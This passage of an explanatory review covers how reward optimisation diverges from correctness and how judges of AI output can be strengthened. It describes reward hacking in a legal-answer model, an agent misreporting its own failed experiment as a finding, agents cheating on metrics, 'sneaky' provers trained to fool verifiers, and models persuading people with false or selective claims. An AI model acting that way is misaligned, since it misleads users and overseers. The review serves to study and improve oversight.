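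Sahoo and Shenk interpret the result as "strategic abstention" and offer a proof that a non-committal answer is the best response to such a reward. But the proof assumes that a model can write equally long, jargon-filled text with or without an answer at the end, and both versions would then earn the same reward. Non-committal essays beat only terse answers such as "Answer: Yes", and they do so because they are longer.

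A technical limit probably explains much of the rest. The model could write at most 256 tokens, but the length reward kept rising until about 308 words, which would not fit within that limit. By the second half of training, the average response had reached 250 tokens, so the answer line, which had to come last, may have been cut off. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they cannot separate this from a learned tendency to avoid committing to an answer. Testing the trained model with a higher limit would settle the question. They also trained only one model, in a single run.

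Under either explanation, the reward rose while the responses became less useful. The size of the loss depends on the scoring. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and a missing one counts as 0, the average score fell from 0.10 to about 0.035. The drop was small because the starting model was already close to chance, so leaving questions unanswered could not lower its score much. Ordinary accuracy scoring would have penalised missing answers heavily, while this reward did not penalise them at all. Neither accounts for whether the model had good reason to abstain.

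The researchers' checks did not reliably catch the problem. One scored how lawyerly a response looked, but the score depended almost entirely on length, so it reached its ceiling along with the reward. Another tested whether the cited cases had plausible names, but it required little more than two names of at least three letters each. All 12 case names found in one set of responses passed, including "Boxx v. Long", which appeared five times. Some of the other names were probably shortened references to real cases, so only a search of a case database could show which ones the model had made up.

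Their proposed repairs include asking for the answer first, penalising responses without one and counting only citations that a database confirms. A reward for correctness would also help, but only if it were large enough. A bare "Answer: Yes" scored about −1.1, while responses late in training averaged about 1.0, so a correct short answer would need a bonus of more than 2 to score as well as a long essay that never reaches a conclusion.

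### Equal benchmark scores, unequal work

Even accurate checkers cover only tasks that someone can score automatically. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which uses such tasks, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results on tasks from Epoch's everyday work, which people graded by hand. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Fable 5.2 was 17 points higher. None of the six models tested met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task.

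Each percentage is the share of requirements met on a rubric that a human employee's work would also have to satisfy. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a score of 65% is still a failed task, since someone would have to find and fix the remaining faults. Models may also have passed mostly the easier items. In their October round, an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, ran a pilot experiment with such a low token budget that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A grader who read only the write-up could easily have accepted this finding, because the mistake was in the experiment's set-up.

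In the November round, models also preferred their own output to better work by people. This is a reason not to replace the human graders with model judges to save time.

Two models that tie on the index may be good at different things. For the previous pair, Lee reports overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on mathematics benchmarks alone, but on software engineering it scored 164, behind Fable 5.1's 167. An average can hide such differences, and a set of office tasks may happen to suit one model's strengths. Some benchmarks are also flawed. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch, in its latest reviews, verified one benchmark and judged three flawed, but could not assess four others because too little information had been published about them.

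Hand grading also has limits. Epoch's October round used only 11 tasks, and some, such as designing a chart in its house style, depend on the organisation's taste. The earlier pair tied at 65% in that round, so models with equal index scores do not always differ when graded by hand. Rankings can also change with the type of work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, finance and chip design, although they considered it weak at software engineering. Epoch's 17-point gap therefore shows that the index missed a large difference in one organisation's work. It does not show that Fable 5.2 is better at work in general or that OpenAI had tuned its model to the benchmarks.

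## Judges that are harder to fool

Raters and automatic graders approve wrong answers when they lack the evidence, time or skill to find the mistakes. Correcting a reward model's bias toward long answers does not remove those limits. Some researchers have therefore tried to help the judge, for example by adding an opponent who points out errors or by training models to write solutions that are easier to check. If this works, human approval (R-human) follows correctness (R*) more closely, and a model has to give more correct answers to win more approval.

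### Debate

In a debate, two models defend opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in 2018 as a way to train safe AI systems. Suppose the question is what `round(2.5)` returns in Python, and the judge cannot run the code. A model defending 3 can cite the school rule of rounding halves up and truthfully point out that `round(3.5)` is 4. But if its opponent can show the judge a verified output of 2, the judge will reject 3 however well the case for it is written.

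*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on QuALITY, the reading dataset that Wen and colleagues also used. The debaters could read the whole story, typically about 7,000 tokens of science fiction. The judge saw only the question, two possible answers and the debaters' arguments. Each debate had three rounds, so each debater could criticise its opponent and then defend itself. A program checked every quotation against the story and marked it verified or unverified, and the judge had instructions to trust only the verified ones.

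For comparison, other judges relied on a single adviser who had also read the story. The researchers had this adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time, without telling the judge when. Both formats allowed 900 words of argument in total. GPT-4-Turbo played the debaters and advisers, and each time a second prompt picked the most persuasive of 16 drafts. The table shows how often judges chose the right answer.

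| Help for the judge | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Single adviser | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

GPT-4-Turbo scored 92.5% when it could read the full story, so debate recovered about 60% of the accuracy the judge lost by not reading it. The 21 human judges were also better at recognising when they might be wrong. They were at least 75% confident in their debate verdicts on about two thirds of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were right.

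The single adviser's results show that a judge may learn little from one confident source. Half the advice was wrong, so a judge's accuracy was 50% plus half the difference between how often it accepted right advice and how often it accepted wrong advice. GPT-4-Turbo's 54% accuracy therefore means it accepted right advice only eight percentage points more often than wrong advice.

### More persuasive debaters

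Khan and colleagues then varied how persuasive the debaters were. They created 20 debaters from four language models by changing the number of drafts and by having some models revise their arguments after criticism. Each debater earned a tournament rating based on its wins, on the same scale as Arena's. The judge decided who won, so the ratings measured persuasion without using the correct answers.

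When copies of the same model debated each other, judges were more accurate if the model had a higher rating. But when judges heard from a single adviser, a more persuasive adviser made them less accurate.

The rating formula helps explain the difference. Let C be a model's rating when it defends right answers and I its rating when it defends wrong ones. If two copies debate, the judge should pick the right answer with probability

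1 / (1 + 10^((I − C)/400))

When the side arguing for the correct answer leads by 200 points, judges are right 76% of the time. If optimisation makes both sides 100 points more persuasive, the lead and the accuracy stay the same. Accuracy improves only if the correct side gains more, as it did in these debates.

A single adviser has no opponent, so a more persuasive case for a wrong answer misleads more judges. If half the advice is right, a judge who accepts 90% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice is correct 65% of the time. If optimisation raises those rates to 95% and 80%, overall approval rises from 75% to 87.5%, but the judge's accuracy falls to 57.5%. Khan and colleagues suggest that their models already argued well for right answers, so optimisation had more room to improve their arguments for wrong ones.

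Verified evidence was important in both formats. Accuracy fell when the researchers removed the quotations and left only arguments, but it was much higher with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together. The arguments evidently helped the wrong side more, and much of the benefit of debate came from having someone search the story for passages that contradicted a false claim. When human judges got a debate wrong, it was usually because the debater with the right answer had quoted poorly.

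### Limits of debate

Earlier experiments were less encouraging. In two studies from 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that neither one nor two turns of debate helped people answer hard reading questions. In 2023, Michael and colleagues reported that debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters were people, but they found no benefit when the debaters were language models.

Later work suggests that the gains from debate depend on what information the judge lacks. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to tasks such as mathematics and coding. Debate again beat a single adviser with a randomly assigned answer, but it clearly improved on a judge answering alone only when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. Results on the other tasks were mixed.

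Debate also requires a judge who can follow it. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5-Turbo became markedly less accurate as a judge when debates ran beyond two rounds. Model judges preferred longer arguments, even when they were weaker, and sometimes believed quotations marked as unverified. Human judges were no more accurate when they could question the debaters. An honest opponent may also be unable to refute some wrong arguments in a way the judge can follow. Barnes described this in 2020 as the "obfuscated arguments problem", in which an argument is so long and tangled that the opponent knows it has a flaw but can't locate it.

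The optimisation in these debates was also light. Choosing the best of 16 drafts for each argument gives a KL divergence of at most about 1.8 from the model's ordinary output, and the models sometimes conceded when told to defend a wrong answer. Long reinforcement learning that rewards winning debates could remove that habit. The favourable result therefore covers moderately optimised, fairly honest models debating a question that decisive evidence can settle, before a judge who can recognise that evidence.

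### Training solutions to be checkable

Rewarding correct answers can make a model's work harder to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained a GPT-4-series model on school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for reaching the right answer. Accuracy rose, but the model began to solve each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. The researchers gave contractors 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct. They judged the starting model's solutions reliably but were slower and less accurate after training, especially on problems the model often got wrong.

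To keep the solutions readable, the researchers trained the model, which they call the prover, against a much smaller verifier, often with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. The two models learned from separate halves of a set of problems with known answers. Each round of training went as follows:

1. The verifier learned to score right solutions above wrong ones. Its examples came from the starting model and the provers of earlier rounds, with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions.
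2. The researchers told the prover to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". A helpful prover had to convince the verifier with a right solution, a sneaky one with a wrong solution.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusted the prover using the known answers and the verifier's scores.
4. Both models went back to their original weights for the next round, but the new verifier's examples now included the latest prover's solutions.

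The prover's reward depends on *v*, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for a batch of solutions to the same problem. If *v* is above zero, the reward is *v* for a solution that fits the prover's role and −*v* for one that does not. If *v* is zero or less, the reward is −1. A helpful prover therefore gets 0.8 for a right solution that scores 0.8 above average, and −0.8 for an equally convincing wrong one. A reward based only on the verifier's score would be the same for both.

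Over successive rounds, sneaky provers needed more training to fool the verifier, and their mistakes became subtler. In one late example, the only mistake was in turning a sentence of the problem into an equation. The helpful prover became more accurate, and contractors judged its solutions faster and more reliably. By the end, contractors could judge its solutions as well as the starting model's, although the helpful prover solved substantially more problems.

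It still solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". A developer may be able to avoid this loss by letting one model reason in whatever way works best, then training another to turn the reasoning into a readable proof.

The method narrows the gap between training reward and correctness, because the prover's reward depends partly on the known answers. It also narrows the gap between human approval and correctness if solutions that a small model can check are also easier for people to check. The contractors' results support this, but only for school mathematics. Contractors also seemed to find the sneaky prover's later solutions harder to judge, as expected if they and the small verifier miss similar mistakes. That result comes from a pilot study that may have had design flaws.

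When the verifier was ten thousand times smaller than the prover, training was unstable and produced weak provers. When the two were the same size, the prover performed well, but its solutions were hard to read and the verifier did not become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that very small verifiers cannot check the work, and that a prover the same size as its verifier can predict the verifier's mistakes. They did not rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

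They also tried rewarding the prover for the verifier's score alone, as ordinary RLHF does with a reward model. They trained the prover until its accuracy fell below 20%, added its solutions to the verifier's examples and started again. The collapse generally took longer in later rounds, so updating the verifier made it harder to exploit. But human accuracy did not change significantly between rounds, so a more robust automatic judge does not necessarily lead to answers that people can check. The human result again comes from a possibly flawed pilot.

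### Critics that point out errors

Raters may recognise a mistake they would otherwise miss if someone points it out. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained language models as critics that point out problems in code. On code with real mistakes made by language models, evaluators preferred the critics' comments to human ones 63% of the time. The critics also caught more bugs than contractors OpenAI paid to review code.

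The critics found hundreds of errors in answers from ChatGPT's training data that raters had marked "flawless", even though most of the tasks did not involve code. This is a more direct sign that critics could improve training.

Critics also report bugs that do not exist, which can lead a rater to reject a correct answer. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones, so they could evidently dismiss some false alarms. The method requires this skill, because raters must be able to check a reported bug even if they did not find it themselves.

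False alarms become a bigger problem as the model under review improves. Suppose a critic flags 80% of faulty answers and 20% of good ones. If half of 1,000 answers are faulty, the critic raises 400 real alarms and 100 false ones. If only 100 are faulty, it raises 80 real alarms and 180 false ones, so a rater who trusts every alarm will reject more good answers than bad. OpenAI trained the critics with RLHF too, so a critic can earn reward by inventing a convincing fault whenever the rater doesn't check it.

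### Judging research proposals

Someone could eventually verify the mistakes that debaters, provers and critics dealt with. There is no such check on deciding which research project is worth doing, but developers would need model judges to decide this well if they wanted to automate AI safety research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models share the judgement of experienced safety researchers. A model sees 92 pairs of research proposals and must pick the proposal in each pair that a researcher preferred.

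Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Their first judgements agreed with other researchers' 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% among judgements that a researcher was strongly confident in. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that a researcher had scored at least 2 points apart, and estimated human agreement at 77%.

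The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. The weakest scored about 41%, and only Fable 5 was distinguishable from chance. Even its 60% is weak evidence of skill, because the score of a model guessing on 92 pairs has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. If all 19 models had guessed independently, the highest score would have been about 60% on average. However, Fable 5 rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and improved by a similar amount when it had to score each proposal separately.

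Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol performed near chance on this test, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Baig and colleagues still think future models could close the gap with people, partly because Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions.

Some of the models' mistakes resemble those of other automatic judges. Swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, although the instructions told both models and researchers not to focus on this. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points on pairs where both proposals answered the same question, but there were only 18 such pairs.

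The labels also don't establish which project would have produced better research. They record what one researcher strongly preferred, so even a perfect score would show agreement with experts, not correctness. One commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that the models had used few tokens and had no web search. Another asked about letting the models debate, since the researchers had been able to discuss their views.

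A larger set of proposals would at least reduce the noise. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,099 machine-learning proposals drawn from papers submitted to the ICLR conference, each labelled using the reviewers' soundness scores. These labels are also expert opinions, but on the narrower question of whether a method is viable.

### Research with a measurable target

AI agents have done much better at safety research when they could measure their progress. Anthropic reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026) that agents reduced ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents proposed a training method, tested it on a benchmark for the failure and used the result to choose what to try next.

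The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours to work on the same benchmarks. For deception, the agents closed 85% of the safety gap, compared with 20% for the human researchers, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. Starting the agents from human ideas did not improve their results.

The researchers also tested the winning methods on a benchmark that the agents had not used and in longer simulated conversations. The methods still worked, including on models up to 4.7 times larger, and did not reduce general capability. The original scores are therefore unlikely to have come merely from luck or from exploiting one benchmark.

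The success is consistent with the low scores on TASTE, because the agents could try a proposal and measure the result instead of having to judge it by reading. For a failure with a good benchmark, this replaces an unreliable judgement with an experiment. It narrows the gap between training reward and correctness only as far as the benchmark captures the failure, and someone still has to decide whether it does.

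Other automated research has gone less smoothly. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* (2026) describes three case studies at Arcadia Impact. Agents told to raise a score sometimes cheated openly, and it was hard to predict when they would. They also often misunderstood the aim behind the metric. Each run produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes full of jargon, and researchers who read through them were often mistaken about what had happened.

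*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that such errors could add up to a safety case that wrongly persuades developers that a dangerous model is safe, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the research. The forum version adds that more evidence may not help much, because agents that share weights and training data tend to make the same mistakes. Ten reviewers who each miss a certain flaw 30% of the time would all miss it about six times in a million if their errors were independent, but 30% of the time if they all had the same blind spot.

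## Whether persuasiveness and accuracy rise together

Better judges make it harder for a model to win approval with wrong answers. Developers also change the models, by making them larger or training them further, and this can affect accuracy and persuasiveness in three ways. Both can rise, as when a model learns more facts and can support its answers better. One can rise while the other stays the same, as when a model gives the same answers but explains them more convincingly. Or one can rise while the other falls, as when a model wins people over with false claims.

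By the covariance formula, training a model to change people's minds will raise its accuracy only if its more persuasive replies also tend to be more accurate. Whether they do may vary by model and topic, so researchers have to measure persuasiveness and accuracy in the same conversations.

### Size, selection and imitation

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments involving 76,977 British adults, 707 political issues and 19 language models. The researchers told each model which side to argue for. Participants rated their agreement with that side from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation with the model, which lasted nine minutes on average. The persuasive effect is the difference in final ratings between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

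To measure accuracy, the researchers used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 checkable claims from more than 91,000 conversations. A second OpenAI model searched the web and scored each claim from 0 to 100, and claims scoring above 50 counted as accurate. On a sample of claims, these scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of claims were accurate.

The table shows how four differences between models affected the two measures, in percentage points.

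| Comparison | Persuasion | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the training compute, same post-training | +1.83 | Rose with size |
| Choosing replies with a persuasion reward model | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 against August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |

To isolate the effect of size, Hackenburg and colleagues gave open models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters the same training in ordinary conversation. The larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, size no longer clearly predicted persuasion, and accuracy varied widely. In one experiment, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about the same share as for the far smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The share for the older GPT-3.5 was about 13 percentage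 points lower.

The persuasion reward model was trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's opinion. At each turn, Llama 3.1 wrote at least 12 replies and the reward model picked one, a method called best-of-n sampling. With 12 replies, the KL divergence from the original model is at most about 1.6 per reply, so the optimisation was light, yet accuracy still fell. The experiment doesn't show whether accuracy would keep falling under long reinforcement learning. The same method made commercial models only 0.63 points more persuasive, possibly because their candidate replies were too similar for the selection to make much difference.

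The imitation training used 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. Llama 3.1 became more accurate but not clearly more persuasive. Many of those conversations may have come from larger models, which were more accurate, so Llama could have learned their accuracy along with their style.

The two versions of GPT-4o show the sharpest trade-off but are also the hardest to interpret. The researchers attribute the difference to post-training because both versions are probably the same size, but outsiders don't know what OpenAI changed. The March version came out a month before the sycophantic update, so that update can't be the cause.

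### False claims as a by-product

The models argued in eight styles, such as telling stories or appealing to moral values. They were most persuasive when told to use facts and evidence, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when told only to be persuasive. They also made the most checkable claims when told to use facts and evidence. Across the eight styles, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion.

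The same instruction made the most persuasive models less accurate. With it, the March version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, of which 78% were accurate. A model that has to produce many claims may run out of ones it can get right reliably and start adding plausible guesses.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training. The persuasive effect would be 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. The number of claims would rise from 5.6 to 22.5 per conversation, and the inaccurate share from 16% to 30%. Each conversation would therefore contain roughly 16 accurate claims instead of 5, and 7 inaccurate ones instead of 1.

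These figures don't show whether false claims themselves make a model more persuasive. They could, because a model that can invent evidence can fit it to the argument. But when the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information, its persuasive effect fell by a statistically insignificant 0.73 points. Across all conditions, conversations with more false claims were also no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. False claims therefore seem to be a by-product of making many claims. The fabrication test is weak evidence by itself, however, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points.

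Later experiments found a similar pattern. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders, including champion debaters. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

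A reward model trained on the preferences of listeners who favour replies with many claims, but don't penalise false ones, will score replies the same way. If the language model's replies with the most claims are also its least accurate, reward and accuracy will be negatively correlated, and training will lower accuracy even though no listener prefers falsehoods.

The number of claims only partly explains persuasiveness, though. *AI out-persuades expert humans* also tested AI models limited to the debaters' message length and typing speed. Claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and the persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, but the limits also changed the length and pace of the conversation. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of AI models arguing against conspiracy theories, found that telling the model to be brief halved the length of its replies and cut its claims by about a third,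 to 17.7, without a detectable loss of persuasion. Telling it not to use facts sharply weakened the effect. Extra claims may therefore matter less once a model has made many.

### Arguing for false conclusions

Most political issues have true facts on both sides, so a model can argue either side without inventing anything. Conspiracy theories are a harder test, because most are false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued for or against it. An automatic fact-check rated 91% of the theories in the first three experiments as false.

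Those three experiments used different versions of GPT-4o. The table shows the average change in belief, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the share of the model's claims that the fact-check rated as clearly false.

| Version of GPT-4o | Change when promoting the theory | Change when debunking it | False claims when promoting | False claims when debunking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
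| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

In the first two experiments, the model changed people's beliefs about as much when promoting a theory as when debunking it, so arguing for the truth gave no advantage on average. Instructing the model to use only accurate arguments then cut its persuasiveness by more than half when it promoted theories, but made no significant difference when it debunked them.

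Part of this drop came from the model failing to promote the theory in 14.8% of the conversations in which it was supposed to, often because it began to present accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations, so it must have risen by about 7.8 points in the rest to produce the overall average of 4.6. Accurate arguments for the theories were therefore less persuasive than unrestricted ones, but they still increased belief.

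This result differs from the finding that fabrication did not help models persuade people about politics, possibly because true supporting facts are plentiful for most policies but scarce for false theories. If so, a model arguing for a policy gains little from fabrication, while a model promoting a false theory is much less persuasive when it can't invent evidence. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

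Accurate claims can also lead people to a wrong conclusion. In each of Costello and colleagues' three experiments, belief rose even in the quarter of promoting conversations with the most accurate claims, by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points respectively. The models could select suggestive facts and leave out the context, as Liang and colleagues' shopping assistants did.

In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) trained models to persuade through selective disclosure of this kind. They used the theory of Bayesian persuasion, in which a sender chooses what information to reveal and a rational receiver takes the sender's strategy into account. Suppose a product suits 30% of customers, and each customer buys only if the chance that it suits them is at least 50%. With no information, nobody buys, which is the right decision for 70% of them. With full information, the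 30% whom the product suits buy it and everyone decides correctly, so sales and accuracy both rise.

But the seller can sell more with a lenient suitability test that passes every suitable customer and three in seven of the others. Then 60% of customers pass. Half of those who pass are suitable, which is enough for everyone who passes to buy. Sales have risen from zero to 60% of customers, but only 70% of customers have decided correctly, the same as with no information. The seller has reported every test result truthfully, and the customers know how lenient the test is. Cheng and You used reinforcement learning to teach Llama 3.2 3B to persuade another language model in a similar setting, and its results came to roughly match those of much larger models.

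In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues tested newer models and allowed them to invent evidence. When told to promote a theory, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. The more persuasive models made a smaller share of false claims, at 41%, 82% and 89% respectively. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but a larger share of false claims did not guarantee more persuasion. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in most conversations, whatever its instructions, and lowered belief by 14 points. Only 3.6% of its claims were false.

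Truth had some advantages that don't show up in the averages. In the first experiment, debunking moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, compared with 7% for promotion. When a model later corrected the false claims, people ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. Debunking also had a much larger effect than promotion on what people said they would post on social media.

It is less clear which side training on users' ratings would favour. In the first two experiments, people rated the promoting model's arguments as stronger and more informative than the debunking model's. But when the researchers pooled all four experiments and counted only conversations in which the model followed its instructions, they reported higher ratings for debunking.

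### Training for simulated audiences

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over an audience while telling them to be truthful, whereas Costello and colleagues told theirs to mislead people. The models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each item, GPT-4o-mini simulated 20 people with different personalities, who chose between two messages and explained their choices.

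El and Zou tried two training methods. In one, the model learned to imitate the messages that most of the audience preferred. In the other, called text feedback, it also learned to predict the audience's comments. They then used GPT-4o to check the messages for misleading content. The table shows the results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the untrained model, minus 50 percentage points.

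| Task | Qwen: gain | Qwen: false or misleading messages | Llama: gain | Llama: false or misleading messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | +0.5 points | 0.9% → 1.3% | +5.9 points | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | +3.0 points | 5.7% → 7.2% | +4.9 points | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | +7.5 points | 1.7% → 4.8% | +2.4 points | 7.8% → 5.5% |

In five of the six cases, the trained model misled more often. In one example, a post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80, when the news story reported at least 78. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which became both more popular and more accurate. Qwen's sales pitches became slightly less accurate but hardly more popular.

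The percentage increases in the paper's abstract look larger than the absolute changes because they are relative to low starting rates. The 188.6% rise in disinformation, for instance, is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different runs, the first using imitation and the second using text feedback.

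The false statements can't explain most of the gains unless GPT-4o missed many misleading pitches. The share of Llama's sales pitches that were misleading rose by only 0.3 percentage points. Even if each of these extra pitches had gone from a 50% chance of winning to a certain win, the win rate would have risen by less than 0.2 points, not 5.9. As in the political experiments, false statements seem to have accompanied successful persuasion without causing much of it.

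El and Zou confirmed one result with people, who preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches to the original model's in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. But the comparisons measured preference, not whether the pitches changed anyone's beliefs about a product.

### Preference optimisation without a clear gain

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (October 2026) found no gain in persuasion from training on preferences. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B in three stages. The model first learned from conspiracy websites, which made it stop refusing requests for persuasive text. It then imitated persuasive arguments. The last stage used a variant of direct preference optimisation on pairs of arguments for the same claim, one of which had changed readers' opinions more than the other.

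The researchers divided 835 Americans into five groups, who read texts on ten political issues and rated their agreement before and after each one. Three groups each read texts from a different stage of the model, one read GPT-4's texts, and a control group read neutral texts. Training the model to imitate persuasive arguments increased the average change in opinion by 0.30 standard deviations compared with the conspiracy-trained model. Preference optimisation added only 0.03, indistinguishable from zero.

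These results are almost the reverse of those from the 2025 experiments, in which a reward model increased persuasion and imitation did not. Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model learned from tens of thousands of new conversations. Dalmiere and colleagues instead built their preference pairs from arguments the model had already imitated, and chose the training settings by checking whether the output was coherent rather than persuasive, so the last stage may have changed the model very little.

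The study was also too small to rule out a useful gain from preference optimisation. With about 175 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from roughly −0.18 to 0.24 standard deviations, and the upper end is close to the gain from imitation. GPT-4's personalised arguments did no better than neutral text, although similar models had done well in other experiments. This suggests that short texts were a poor way to detect persuasion.

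Dalmiere and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so their study can't show whether the model became more truthful or less. It does show that preference training doesn't automatically make a model more persuasive. The effect of this training depends on what the preference data contains, how much training changes the model and what the model has already learned.

### Persuasion tests of newer models

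*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash persuaded people more than real campaign advertisements did. In the opinion experiments with human experts, elite debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, moved them by 4.6 points more. Some of these models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, so high persuasiveness did not require a particular level of accuracy. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

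*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) provides the best evidence that a newer model can be both persuasive and accurate. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults discussed a policy with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. The model received the same instruction to argue with facts and evidence that had reduced the accuracy of GPT-4o's March 2025 version to 62%. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points among people who received no warning about the chatbot. Across all the conversations, 95.7% of the model's 12,681 claims were accurate according to the same fact-checking method.

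Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that newer models may be able to provide more information without losing as much accuracy. They point out that GPT-5.6 Terra made 2.0 claims per message, nearly three times the average in the 2025 experiments. But that average covers all eight styles of argument. Under the facts-and-evidence instruction, the March version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, or about 3.6 per message if its conversations had the average seven turns. GPT-5.6 Terra was far more accurate, but it made only about 8.5 claims per conversation, partly because its conversations were shorter.

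The two studies also differ in that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose 60 issues on which earlier models had been especially persuasive and checked the claims more than a year later, when different information was available online. The result still shows that a persuasive model can keep false claims to about 4%, at least when it has plenty of true facts to draw on.

Persuasion can also change a lot while accuracy stays almost the same. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr told one group of participants that the chatbot would try to persuade them and showed them its instructions. The chatbot's claims were about as accurate for this group as for people who received no warning (95.2% versus 96.3%), but its persuasive effect was half as large, at 6.3 points. Labelling the content only as AI-generated made no meaningful difference. But warnings about intent may not always work. In *Just the Facts*, telling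 people that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably reduce its effect on conspiracy beliefs.

### From opinions to factual answers

These experiments do not directly measure what happens when someone asks an assistant a factual question. Most political opinions can't be scored as right or wrong, so shifting someone's opinion by ten points is not in itself an error. The accuracy scores apply to individual claims, and a model can reach a wrong answer from true claims or a right one using false claims. The researchers also told the models which side to argue for, whereas an assistant normally chooses its own answer. And ordinary RLHF rewards responses for being preferred by raters, not for changing anyone's mind.

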